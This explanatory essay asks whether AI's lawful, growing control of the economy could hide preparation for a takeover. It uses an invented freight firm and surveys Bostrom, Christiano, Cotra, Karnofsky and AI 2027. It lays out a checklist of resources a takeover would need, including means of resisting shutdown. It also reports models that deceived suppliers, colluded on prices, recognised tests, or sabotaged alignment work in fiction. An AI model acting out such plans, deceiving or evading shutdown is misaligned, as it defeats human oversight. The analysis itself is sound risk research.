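# Growing legitimate AI control of the economy as cover for takeover preparation

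## The argument and the terms it uses

Companies and public bodies are handing more of their decisions to artificial intelligence, and most of that transfer is lawful, deliberate and profitable. In an AI takeover, by contrast, AI systems would actively seize power and leave humanity unable to take it back. Writers on AI risk have long asked how an AI could get the money, machinery and trusted positions it would need to seize power. Some have suggested that it might not need to steal or hide much, because people would hand over most of what it needed in the ordinary course of business. An AI preparing to seize power could then look much like an AI doing its job well.

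Orrell Freight, an invented company, runs 400 trucks from three depots. Its owners install an AI manager to set prices. The manager quotes for several thousand loads a day, far more than the old sales desk could, and margins rise. A year later the board adds purchasing to its duties, since it can use its forecasts of next month's loads to work out how much fuel to order. The company then switches to electric trucks and learns that the grid operator cannot supply its depots for four years, so the board lets the manager build a solar field with batteries and backup generators. These also power the computers on which the manager runs. When warehouse workers become hard to find, the manager proposes robot warehouses, and the board compares bids and signs. The difficulty is that every step has a business case, a vote approving it and an invoice.

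Now suppose that the manager has an aim nobody gave it, and that it favoured the generators and the robots partly because they would be useful when it moved against human control. Each spring, an analyst at Orrell's bank reviews the company's loan by reading the board minutes, visiting the depots and checking the accounts. If the argument is right, she would find nothing in the company's growth to distinguish it from a firm whose manager cared only about freight.

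### The terms

In the second version of the story, the manager is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes an AI that ends up with goals no human wants, and treats the idea that such a system must be conscious to pose a threat as a common misconception.

In both versions the manager has legitimate control, meaning control over assets or decisions that people or the law gave to an AI. The term describes only how the AI got its control and doesn't imply anything about what it will do next. Orrell has also become an AI-run firm, a business in which AI makes most of the operating decisions, regardless of who owns it. Orrell's owners are still human and still collect the dividends.

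Takeover preparation means steps an AI takes partly because it expects them to help it seize power later. The definition follows the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, which counts an AI as taking part in a takeover only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to one. Carlsmith also assumes that the AI sees some realistic chance of success. The word "partly" matters because the same step can also serve an ordinary business purpose. Orrell's manager might buy batteries both to charge trucks and to keep itself running in a conflict with humans. The purchase would then be preparation as well as good business, even though the next depot might make an identical purchase for business reasons alone.

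Two other outcomes are similar to takeover. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without any coordinated bid for power by AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this possibility with the abrupt takeovers described in earlier writing. In power concentration, a few humans gain extreme power through AI that obeys them. For example, Orrell's majority shareholder might use a perfectly obedient manager to corner the freight market and then much else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, lists "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence separately from AI takeover.

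Reversibility is whether humans could take a function back from AI in time and with tolerable losses. Orrell could probably return pricing to human staff within weeks. Its warehouses would be harder to take back if the builders left no aisles for people to walk in. The least reversible case is self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machinery that could maintain and expand themselves if all humans were gone. Ajeya Cotra proposed this milestone in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence.

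The last term, likelihood ratio, comes from statistics and means how many times as probable an observation is if one explanation is true than if the other is. If a manager preparing a takeover would build the solar field with probability 0.9 and an ordinary manager would build it with probability 0.3, the ratio is 3, and the analyst who sees the solar field should triple her odds that the manager is preparing a takeover. If both managers would build it with probability 0.9, the ratio is 1 and her odds should not change.

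### Preparation and open action

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential account of how an AI takeover might happen. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, lists four phases. First, researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly helpful at improving itself. The AI then becomes the main contributor to its own improvement. In the third phase, covert preparation, it forms a robust long-term plan, pretends to be nice and escapes human control if it needs to. In the final phase, overt implementation, it is strong enough that it no longer needs secrecy, and it carries out the plan in the open, perhaps killing humans at the outset to remove opposition.

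Bostrom imagined a single superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at every strategically important task and with no equal in the world. Much of its preparation was secret, though he allowed that it might raise funds through lawful business. In the freight firm case, much more of the preparation takes place through lawful business. Orrell's contracts are on file, its generators stand beside a public road, and the board approved both. The only thing the manager conceals is one of its reasons for wanting them.

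### The premises

The argument has four premises.

1. A takeover needs certain resources and positions.
2. Ordinary deployment supplies most of them.
3. A misaligned AI would do better to wait for them than to strike early.
4. The visible steps are then the same whatever the AI's aims.

Two conclusions follow.

- Watching growth cannot expose preparation.
- Takeover and gradual disempowerment share most of their course.

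The conclusion about watching growth rests directly on premise 4. If both kinds of manager take the same visible steps, each step has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a long record of such steps is no more informative than a short one. The other premises give reasons to expect the steps to match. They match only if a growing business and a planned takeover require much the same purchases, and if a misaligned manager does better by waiting. If a takeover needed something that freight firms never buy, a manager preparing for one would have to acquire it, and the analyst could look for that unusual purchase. If a misaligned manager did better by striking early, it would reveal itself while Orrell's board could still switch it off.

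"Growth" here covers what the manager runs, buys and earns. The conclusion does not apply to an analyst who could inspect the manager's reasoning, or put it in a situation where the two aims would lead to different actions, because that analyst would have a different kind of evidence. The premises describe what an observer would see if an AI were misaligned, and do not imply that any given AI is.

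The conclusion about gradual disempowerment comes from comparing the two histories. In both, people give functions to AI one at a time, for reasons that seemed good at the time, and Orrell's board casts the same votes. In a takeover, Orrell's manager and its counterparts elsewhere eventually act against human control. In gradual disempowerment they never do, but humans find over the years that they no longer control the decisions.

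### Who put forward which part

The argument comes from several authors. Bostrom had already described a takeover as having material requirements, and he counted economic productivity among the abilities an AI could use because money buys much of the rest.

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay by Duncan Sabien for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) dated 14 March 2025, makes the fullest case that ordinary deployment would meet those requirements. MIRI campaigns for developers to stop before their systems become too powerful to control, but essays in this series represent only their authors' views. Sabien's central claim is that superintelligent systems will probably end up controlling important parts of the economy and infrastructure without any hostile act. He argues that humans "will hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically", and will by default miss whatever narrow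 chance they have to take them back.

Sabien begins from the fact that using AI is profitable. In 2016 Google used DeepMind's AI to manage its server cooling and cut the energy needed for cooling by 40 percent. A gain like that soon becomes the baseline, and engineers design the next system assuming the AI will be there. Businesses also tend to install the best AI they can find or afford. A system powerful enough to threaten humanity would, almost by definition, be the best available at a very wide range of tasks, so it would probably already be running many parts of the economy by the time it became dangerous.

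Competition then pushes companies to supervise their AIs less. Sabien imagines two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One has a team study each recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows its AI blindly. Once the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can execute hundreds or thousands more trades a day. Orrell's board would face the same tradeoff if it insisted on reading every quote before it went out.

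Sabien argues that going back is even harder. A hospital that saves 100 patients a week without AI and 200 with it cannot remove the AI without letting 100 more people die each week. Large-scale shutdowns also need agreement. Sabien recounts that when Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the nation's electricity for two minutes as a tribute, but after an outcry President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. The essay deliberately leaves out how AIs come to have bad goals. Its claim about the handover would hold whether the manager at Orrell was well-meaning or misaligned.

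*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the incentives of firms. Companies keep the gains from automation while others bear part of the risk of catastrophe, so it becomes "privately rational" for each company to deploy AI whose work nobody has verified. Without shared means of verification and a serious price on liability, the market drifts towards what the paper calls a Hollow Economy, in which measured activity grows explosively while humans lose control.

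The idea that a misaligned AI would wait also goes back to Bostrom, who called it the treacherous turn. In his passage, which the forum comment *For others who want the resolution to this cliffhanger* reproduces, an AI behaves cooperatively while it is weak, and more so as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning or provocation. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* suggests a longer wait, because a digital system that does not age could plan much further ahead than humans usually do and might therefore prefer restraint.

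In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explained how training could produce AIs that do useful work in the economy while they wait for a chance to take control. He reasoned that training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and that an AI seeking influence for its own ends will score well because good performance is how an AI gets influence. Rewarding systems that seem trustworthy may not help, since seeming trustworthy then becomes the best way to gain influence. Early on, such systems would mostly make themselves useful and look innocuous, for instance by providing services that earn money for their owners. Their incentives would change once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Christiano thought that point would most likely arrive during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. He did not claim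 to know how often training would produce influence-seekers, but he found it very plausible that it would by default.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) come closest to stating that the visible steps would match. In a footnote to *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, they remark that an AI's "power consolidation", unlike a coup led by humans, might appear natural and beneficial to observers and so escape detection. Their setting is narrower than the freight firm's, since their AI works inside the company that developed it, speeding up AI research. It cuts the cost of training new systems to a third, and its impressed developers give it harder work, more resources and more freedom. Orrell's board extends its manager's powers in much the same way, but applying the point to the economy at large extends what Stix and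 colleagues wrote.

Takeover and gradual disempowerment already overlap in *What failure looks like*. In its first half, no AI plots anything, but automated institutions pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or reported crime, and human reasoning slowly loses its influence over society's direction. The second half adds influence-seekers and ends in a sudden loss of control. Christiano also described a quieter ending, in which leaders give orders and discover that the automated institutions beneath them no longer obey. He noted that such "bloodless revolutions" are possible if influence-seekers operate legally. A reader's comment under the post described a case even closer to the freight firm, but on the scale of a country. In it, some states let one AI control their whole economy to gain a competitive advantage, and the AI turns on humanity after gaining a decisive advantage.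 Christiano replied that he thought this would compound the risks he had described.

He has since become more alarmed. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he told a Toronto audience the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. The example given is AI that has overpowered governments and makes the decisions in a domain humans used to control. This is a looser standard than one under which humanity can never recover its power. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of takeover at roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. That figure includes takeover through hacking, political persuasion and new weapons, so it is not an estimate of the chance of a patient takeover through lawful business.

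## What an AI takeover would need

The resources and positions an AI needs for a takeover depend on what it intends to do with humans. An AI that wanted to rule people could keep using their labour, but one that wanted to kill them all would first need machines able to do everything people do for it, including repairing power lines. The bank's analyst could use the same six-item checklist in both cases: computing power and energy, money, physical labour, authority to act, human dependence on the AI, and the means to resist being switched off.

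### The six items

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky argued on his blog Cold Takes that AIs of merely human ability could defeat all of humanity if there were enough of them. His argument doesn't require the extraordinary skill at hacking, persuasion and inventing weapons that Bostrom's superintelligence would use to win. He set aside why AIs might want to attack.

He bases his numbers on computing power. Suppose an AI can do any job that a person could do remotely from a computer, that training it takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run some 300 million copies for a year each, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Those copies could earn money to rent more computers and research ways to fit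 more copies onto each one. A reader objected that training might use up the developer's whole budget. One reply was that a developer with a proven system could probably raise the same amount again.

Any AI takeover would need computing power and the electricity to run it, but the AI would not have to own either. Orrell's manager, for example, uses the company's computing power and electricity.

Money buys most of the other items, but it is also the easiest to replace, because an AI that spends someone else's budget has little need for money of its own. An AI in charge of a government's purchasing could order chips and machinery without earning anything.

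Physical labour is harder to replace. An AI preparing a takeover would need sites built, parts carried and equipment repaired, though humans could do this work for wages without knowing its purpose. The funder Coefficient Giving points out that physical ways of causing harm still depend mostly on humans, and that the most dangerous actions need several people to cooperate. Any of them might refuse or tell others, which gives humans some protection, but a few capable robots in the wrong place could do catastrophic harm long before anyone had built a robot army.

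Authority to act covers signing contracts, approving construction and directing machines or weapons. An AI without authority would have to steal access or find humans to sign for it, and either could expose it. Karnofsky expected companies to give AIs a part in high-level decisions, and perhaps control of robots and military drones, because doing so would be profitable. He did not think a takeover strictly required AIs to be given these roles.

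Human dependence protects an AI from being switched off without any effort on the AI's part. Sabien's hospital could not give up its AI, whatever the AI intended. A takeover by overwhelming force would not need this dependence, but a slower one would rely on it heavily, because the AI could keep acquiring other things it needs while switching it off remained too disruptive.

The last item, the means to resist being switched off, becomes essential once humans realise what is happening. Karnofsky described an "AI headquarters", property where AIs could run servers and factories that humans could not or would not shut down. Human allies might own it, a government might protect it, or the AIs might have enough weapons to deter an attack. He called these examples speculative. He claimed more generally that such a large and skilled population of AIs would probably find some way to make itself secure,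 but this is the least supported step in his argument.

He also counted all the AIs as one side. He answered the objection that many companies and governments would have their own AI by saying that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. That holds only if the AIs cooperate. Readers asked why they would, since systems built for different purposes might have different goals. One reply conceded that there was no clear answer, though AIs trained in similar ways might resemble one another more than they resemble humans. An assessor who used the checklist to add up everything that AI runs across an economy would overstate the danger if the freight manager and the power company's AI would never act together.

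Several of these items can substitute for one another. Authority can replace money, and people who depend on an AI may keep supplying its labour, so an AI that lacks one item may still be dangerous. Every version of a takeover still requires computing power and the energy to run it, labour from some source, and a way to survive when humans try to stop the AI.

### AI that needs no humans

An AI that meant to kill everyone would have to be self-sufficient, which is a much higher standard. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described in Planned Obsolescence what AIs would need to keep copying themselves indefinitely without humans.

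Chips and software would be only a small part of what an AI takeover would need. To keep running, the AIs would have to maintain the power stations, the grid and the buildings that house their chips, presumably with large numbers of robots. To grow, they could at first make their software more efficient so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Once those gains ran out, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants. Over longer periods, they would need substitutes for scarce materials and some defence against disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

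The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI might be capable of running a power plant through robots that haven't been built yet, while humans still do the work. If those humans died, it might not be able to build the robots in time. Cotra doubts that this gap between ability and deployment would last, because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own operations as soon as they can. She would be surprised if regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks delayed adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

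AIs that wiped out humanity before they could maintain themselves would not survive. But Cotra thought it plausible that AIs could take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. Coefficient Giving goes beyond what she wrote when it cites her for the claim that any durable takeover requires self-sufficiency. Robot-run mines and chip factories would help show whether AIs could survive human extinction, but an assessor who waited for them could miss a takeover that left people alive and working.

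Cotra forecast that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She also expected a confusing period in between, with robots in most of the important places and nobody sure whether the few remaining humans were replaceable.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Later in 2026, again in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed measuring progress toward that point by estimating how much a sector's output would fall if all the humans were removed. In every major sector, the answer has always been 100 percent. Modern farms have far better machines than medieval ones, but those machines would sit idle without people to run them.

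A sector reaches adequacy when removing the humans would no longer stop all output. It reaches parity when removing the AIs would do more damage than removing the humans, and supremacy when removing the humans would raise output. Chess has already passed that last point, since a human teamed with a computer can only agree with its moves or make the play worse.

The figures below, invented for a country's freight industry, show how the two losses might change.

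| Stage | Output lost if the humans go | Output lost if the AI goes |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100% | 40% |
| Adequacy | 95% | 50% |
| Parity | 60% | 65% |
| Well past parity | 20% | 85% |
| Supremacy | None: output rises 5% | 95% |

The two losses do not add up to 100 percent because people and machines make each other more productive. Before adequacy, the industry would lose 40 percent of its output without AI and all of it without humans. At parity, humans still do much that the AI does badly, and losing them would cut deliveries by more than half. The row well past parity would meet Cotra's earlier threshold for "full automation" of AI research, a slowdown of less than 25 percent if the leading company fired its technical staff. She called the 25 percent figure arbitrary.

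The two sectors that matter most for a takeover are AI research and AI production, which includes chip factories, their suppliers, power plants and everything else that makes and runs AI systems. Self-sufficient AI requires at least adequacy in production, because output has to continue without people. Cotra thought AI research was already close to adequacy and might have passed it. She guessed that parity would follow a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. Production would come later, as companies installed AI in more places and built enough robots for it to operate. By the time production reached supremacy, she wrote, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AIs could easily take over if they wanted to.

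Adequacy, the point at which AIs could barely manage the work alone, would be hard to observe because no company would hand its research over to them at that point. An assessor would have to use smaller events, such as a strike by warehouse staff, to estimate the loss from removing people.

By November 2026 Cotra was more alarmed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She expected AIs that emerged from such a feedback loop to develop novel weapons very quickly and to overpower human civilisation easily in a conflict. On that view, an AI might be able to win a war well before it had robots in every mine. The magazine cautions that many premises of such forecasts are hotly contested, and Cotra said the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

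### Lee's objections

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagreed by decades about when AI could be self-sufficient. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robotics and self-driving cars, put the chance of it happening within 20 years at under 10 percent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

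Lee's general reason is that things in the physical world take longer than people expect. Six years earlier, he had reported on sidewalk robots that delivered lunches at a university. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no major hardware breakthrough as far as he could tell.

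He then gave four more specific obstacles. First, robot hands lack the touch sensors and fine control of human hands, so picking up an object without crushing it is harder for a robot than dancing. Second, robots wear out faster than human bodies, which can work for decades, and a robot whose elbow motor fails every week is useless to most businesses. Third, experienced workers have tacit knowledge that textbooks leave out. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and manuals behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Fourth, even if robots did 99 percent of each job, people might still be needed in a great many places to do the rest, such as climbing a telephone pole, crawling under a floor to connect a cable, or fixing a jammed machine at a particular mine in Chile.

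Cotra replied that factories already turn out thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and that their main limitation is poor control software. She thought the same had been true of self-driving cars. If AI became good enough to operate existing bodies, the question would be how quickly production could grow. She also suggested two ways AI could acquire chip workers' tacit knowledge. Companies would have good reason to train AI on it, since demand for AI chips was already straining the manufacturers. A sufficiently general AI could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. She thought superintelligent systems might even skip humanoid robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines modelled on biology. Lee doubted that this could happen quickly.

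Coefficient Giving's note cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the largest models for robotic manipulation train on about 1 percent of the computing power that frontier models use elsewhere, and that data seems to be what they lack. More robots at work would produce more data. The finding fits Cotra's view that better control is the main thing missing, but it doesn't address Lee's points about repair costs or the mine in Chile.

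Cotra asked about a weaker milestone, in which AI supplies the knowledge and humans do the physical work with cameras on their heads and instructions in their ears. Lee agreed that an AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, if the humans put up with it, which he hoped they would not. This agreement matters more for takeover than their forecasts do. Lee thought the arrangement would take tens of millions of people, while Cotra suggested that thousands might be enough with millions of robots.

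The number of people needed to keep AI systems running affects who could stop a takeover. Cotra guessed that today's systems need tens of millions, and she wanted someone to map the supply chain and track the figure as it fell. While AIs need tens of millions of people, ordinary workers could shut them down by staying home. If they needed only a few thousand, a small group working by choice or under threat might be enough to keep them running.

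Cotra said she would watch the quality of robotic hands, the rate of robot production and how much of the AI supply chain is automated, and would lengthen her forecast if these stagnated. Lee said the number, cost and repairability of humanoid robots could change his mind. Rapid progress in specialised machines would not sway him much, since a robot bolted to the floor usually needs a human beside it.

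### How fast robots could multiply

Once robots could build robots, growth might be very fast. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, divides the process into three stages: AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories, and eventually very small machines.

The opening stage resembles the society that Cotra and Lee discussed. Workers carry phones or sensors, and AI advises them in real time and reorganises their factories. Forethought estimates that better-directed workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again, which multiplies to about a tenfold gain. This requires no new robots, so by managing workers and firms well, a misaligned AI could get much more physical labour than today's economy supplies.

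For the second stage, Forethought estimated how quickly a stock of robots and factories could double. In 2022 American manufacturers produced value equal to about half the value of their physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Tireless and skilful AI control might cut that to one year or less. A second estimate starts from a single robot. A human labourer earns about $40,000 a year, and a robot that worked day and night at twice the average pace would do $240,000 worth of work. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But new factories take time and money to build, and after several corrections this method also gives a doubling time of about a year. One appendix concludes with a more cautious estimate of a "few years". For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

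Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on experience in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. The shortest possible doubling time might be days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

Lee, by comparison, estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. Starting from 100,000 robots, ten doublings give about 100 million. If each doubling takes a year, that takes ten years, the bottom of Lee's range. With Forethought's acceleration, it takes between two and seven and a half years. So the disagreement over manufacturing is smaller than it looks. Most of the gap between the two forecasts comes from the years before the doublings start, while engineers are still trying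 to make a robot that can do what people do and keep working. Forethought acknowledges that a single component that stayed slow to produce could also hold back everything else.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story in which an AI acquires nearly everything on the checklist with human approval. The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it. Humanity dies in the "race" ending, one of the story's two endings.

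In 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses an AI called Agent-4 to do most of its research. Agent-4 is misaligned and secretly sabotages some of the work meant to keep AI's aims in line with human intentions. Researchers find signs of this, but no proof. A Chinese rival is two months behind, and a joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it rather than to the company.

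Agent-5 proves useful, and the committee gives it more freedom to run data centres, develop products and help the military. It also begins advising senior officials. In 2028 OpenBrain releases it to the public, and both America and China set up special economic zones where AI plans production and the government waives the usual rules. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Human workers build factories following Agent-5's instructions, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

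In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their rival AIs with a single system, which is supposed to serve both nations but actually serves the two misaligned AIs that designed it. The robot economy keeps expanding, and in mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

| Item | What humans approved | What the AIs did in secret |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and energy | Control of OpenBrain's computers; a role in running power plants | Used the computers to build a disloyal successor |
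| Money | Trillions from investors | Nothing described |
| Physical labour | Workers under AI direction, then robots | Nothing described |
| Authority to act | The committee's votes; planning powers in the zones; military roles | Managed the evidence that the committee saw |
| Human dependence | Daily use by officials and the public | Slanted some of its advice |
| Resisting shutdown | New weapons; a treaty installing one AI in both countries | Undermined the monitoring; made a pact with the rival AI |

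In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the AI gained money and labour entirely with human consent. The project writes in its summary that wide deployment was easy to arrange because "it's what the humans wanted to do anyways". The AI's secret steps mostly concerned authority and shutdown, and the decisive ones took place inside one company before the factories were built. Agent-5 mostly followed the rules even when it could plausibly have staged a coup, because humans might still have managed to shut it down.

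Even if the events in *AI 2027* fit together, that doesn't show they are likely. The robot boom is especially fast, reaching a million robots a month. That is more than a thousand times the 10,000 humanoids a year that Cotra mentioned in her debate with Lee, although the robots in the story come in many forms. In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander wrote that a misaligned AI could move against humans once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

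The forecasts behind the *AI 2027* scenario have changed several times. When it was published in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human experts at nearly all mental work, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median as 2028 at publication and the end of 2029 by that August. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034.

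Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and later raised the figure to 75 percent. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. In August, the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's.

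The largest change came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

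Ramez Naam disagrees more sharply in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues from OpenAI's and Google's records of how their staff use AI that it handles much shorter tasks in messy real work than on benchmarks, and that the gap between forecasts and practice is widening. His evidence includes little from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, so the two sides are partly describing different companies. Their dispute is also about research and office work. Faster AI research could shorten the wait for capable robots, but the new forecasts don't measure robot hands, repair costs or how many people it takes to keep a chip factory running.

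## How much of the economy AI already runs

Premise 2 is that ordinary deployment supplies most of what a takeover needs. Much of that deployment hasn't happened yet, but an assessor can at least compare the premise with what people had handed over to AI by the end of 2026. Most published figures on AI are of limited use for this because they measure spending or output rather than control.

### What to measure

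An assessor should distinguish four quantities: the money people spend on AI, the work AI does, the decisions AI makes without human review, and the assets AI can spend, sell or sign away. Only the last two measure legitimate control. Suppose a company called Orrell Freight takes in $120 million a year. Its figures might look like this:

| Quantity | At Orrell |
|---|---|
| Money spent on AI | $3 million a year in fees |
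| Work done by AI | Quotes for all $120 million of sales; a proposal for a $40 million solar field |
| Decisions without human review | Quotes behind $90 million of sales; $20 million of fuel orders |
| Assets AI can dispose of | A fuel account holding $500,000 |

A newspaper could accurately report that AI runs Orrell, a $120 million company, because every sale starts with a quote from the AI manager, even though AI costs only 2.5 percent of Orrell's revenue. The bank's analyst wants to know what the manager could do on a day when nobody was watching. It could send out the smaller quotes, order fuel and empty one account. The solar field should be counted as the manager's work, because the manager wrote the proposal and the board voted on it. Listing the field as an asset at the manager's disposal would overstate the assets it controls by a factor of about 80.

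Using spending to measure control can also hide an increase in control. If the price of AI halved next year and the board stopped reviewing the larger quotes, Orrell's bill would drop to $1.5 million even though AI controlled more of its business. Review can also be a formality. If the sales director approves large quotes in morning batches of 200 and has never refused one, the analyst should count them as unreviewed.

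### Vending machines, real and simulated

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes one of the best-documented attempts to let AI run a business. The company put a version of its model Claude in charge of a small staff shop in an office lunchroom. It worked with Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents (systems that carry out long series of actions by themselves) by giving them real money and tools. In the first phase, the shop lost money. Staff goaded Claude into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

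For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the shopkeeper better tools, including a stock system that always showed what each item had cost. It also made the shopkeeper follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting them, which it considered one of the most helpful changes. The business largely stopped having weeks with a loss, and it expanded to New York and London.

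Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI boss. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The boss approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic suspected that the boss had done more harm than good, since it ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. An assessor should count a model's decisions as lacking human review even when another copy of the model has approved them.

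People kept a good deal of control. The AI shopkeeper could not pay for anything itself, so it had to ask a human before each purchase. Humans stacked the shelves. One employee stopped it from signing a contract that would have broken a 1958 US ban on onion futures. When it proposed hiring a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire one. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that when Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test a machine, they talked it into giving away its entire stock.

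Those failures date from 2025, and later models do better. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, as doubting that humans could now run the machine much better. The article also describes a test in which about 25 journalists sent requests to an Andon agent at once. The agent refused to buy firearms and wasn't fooled by a forged letter on hotel notepaper, but it lost track of orders, recorded some purchases it hadn't made, and then ordered everything the night before the event.

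Andon Labs also runs a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which each model manages a vending machine for a year and is scored on the money in its account at the end. The model has to order stock, set prices and bargain with suppliers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that some of these suppliers are adversarial. Each run starts with $500, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 on average, about 31 times that amount.

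Newer models don't always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol earned $14,428 but Claude Opus 5.5 earned only $9,235, less than the older Opus 5. All three models in that test deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an earlier contest between models in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. This behavior is weak evidence of any wider aim, because the pursuit of simulated profit is enough to explain it. But it suggests that an owner who picks the most profitable model may not get the most honest one.

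Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, finished only twelfth in a test of running a vending machine. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper describing it. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customer complaints were exam questions, and it placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. Its score may therefore understate how well it would run a business it believed was real.

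Success in the simulation has not yet carried over to starting companies from nothing. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs think up businesses and run them with real money. By early December 2026, eight of these businesses, including a same-day printing service for funeral programmes, had made a combined 11 sales and lost $1,142 in total.

### A shop and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses with premises and staff. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month for their San Francisco experiment, a shop called Andon Market, then gave a Claude-based agent named Luna $100,000 and a corporate card. Luna chose the stock, advertised for staff, interviewed about 20 people and hired two.

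Five months later a little over $60,000 was left. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts the shop's revenue at about $20,000, roughly what Andon Labs had paid Anthropic for the AI alone. Luna charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. It gave days off generously, but Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law.

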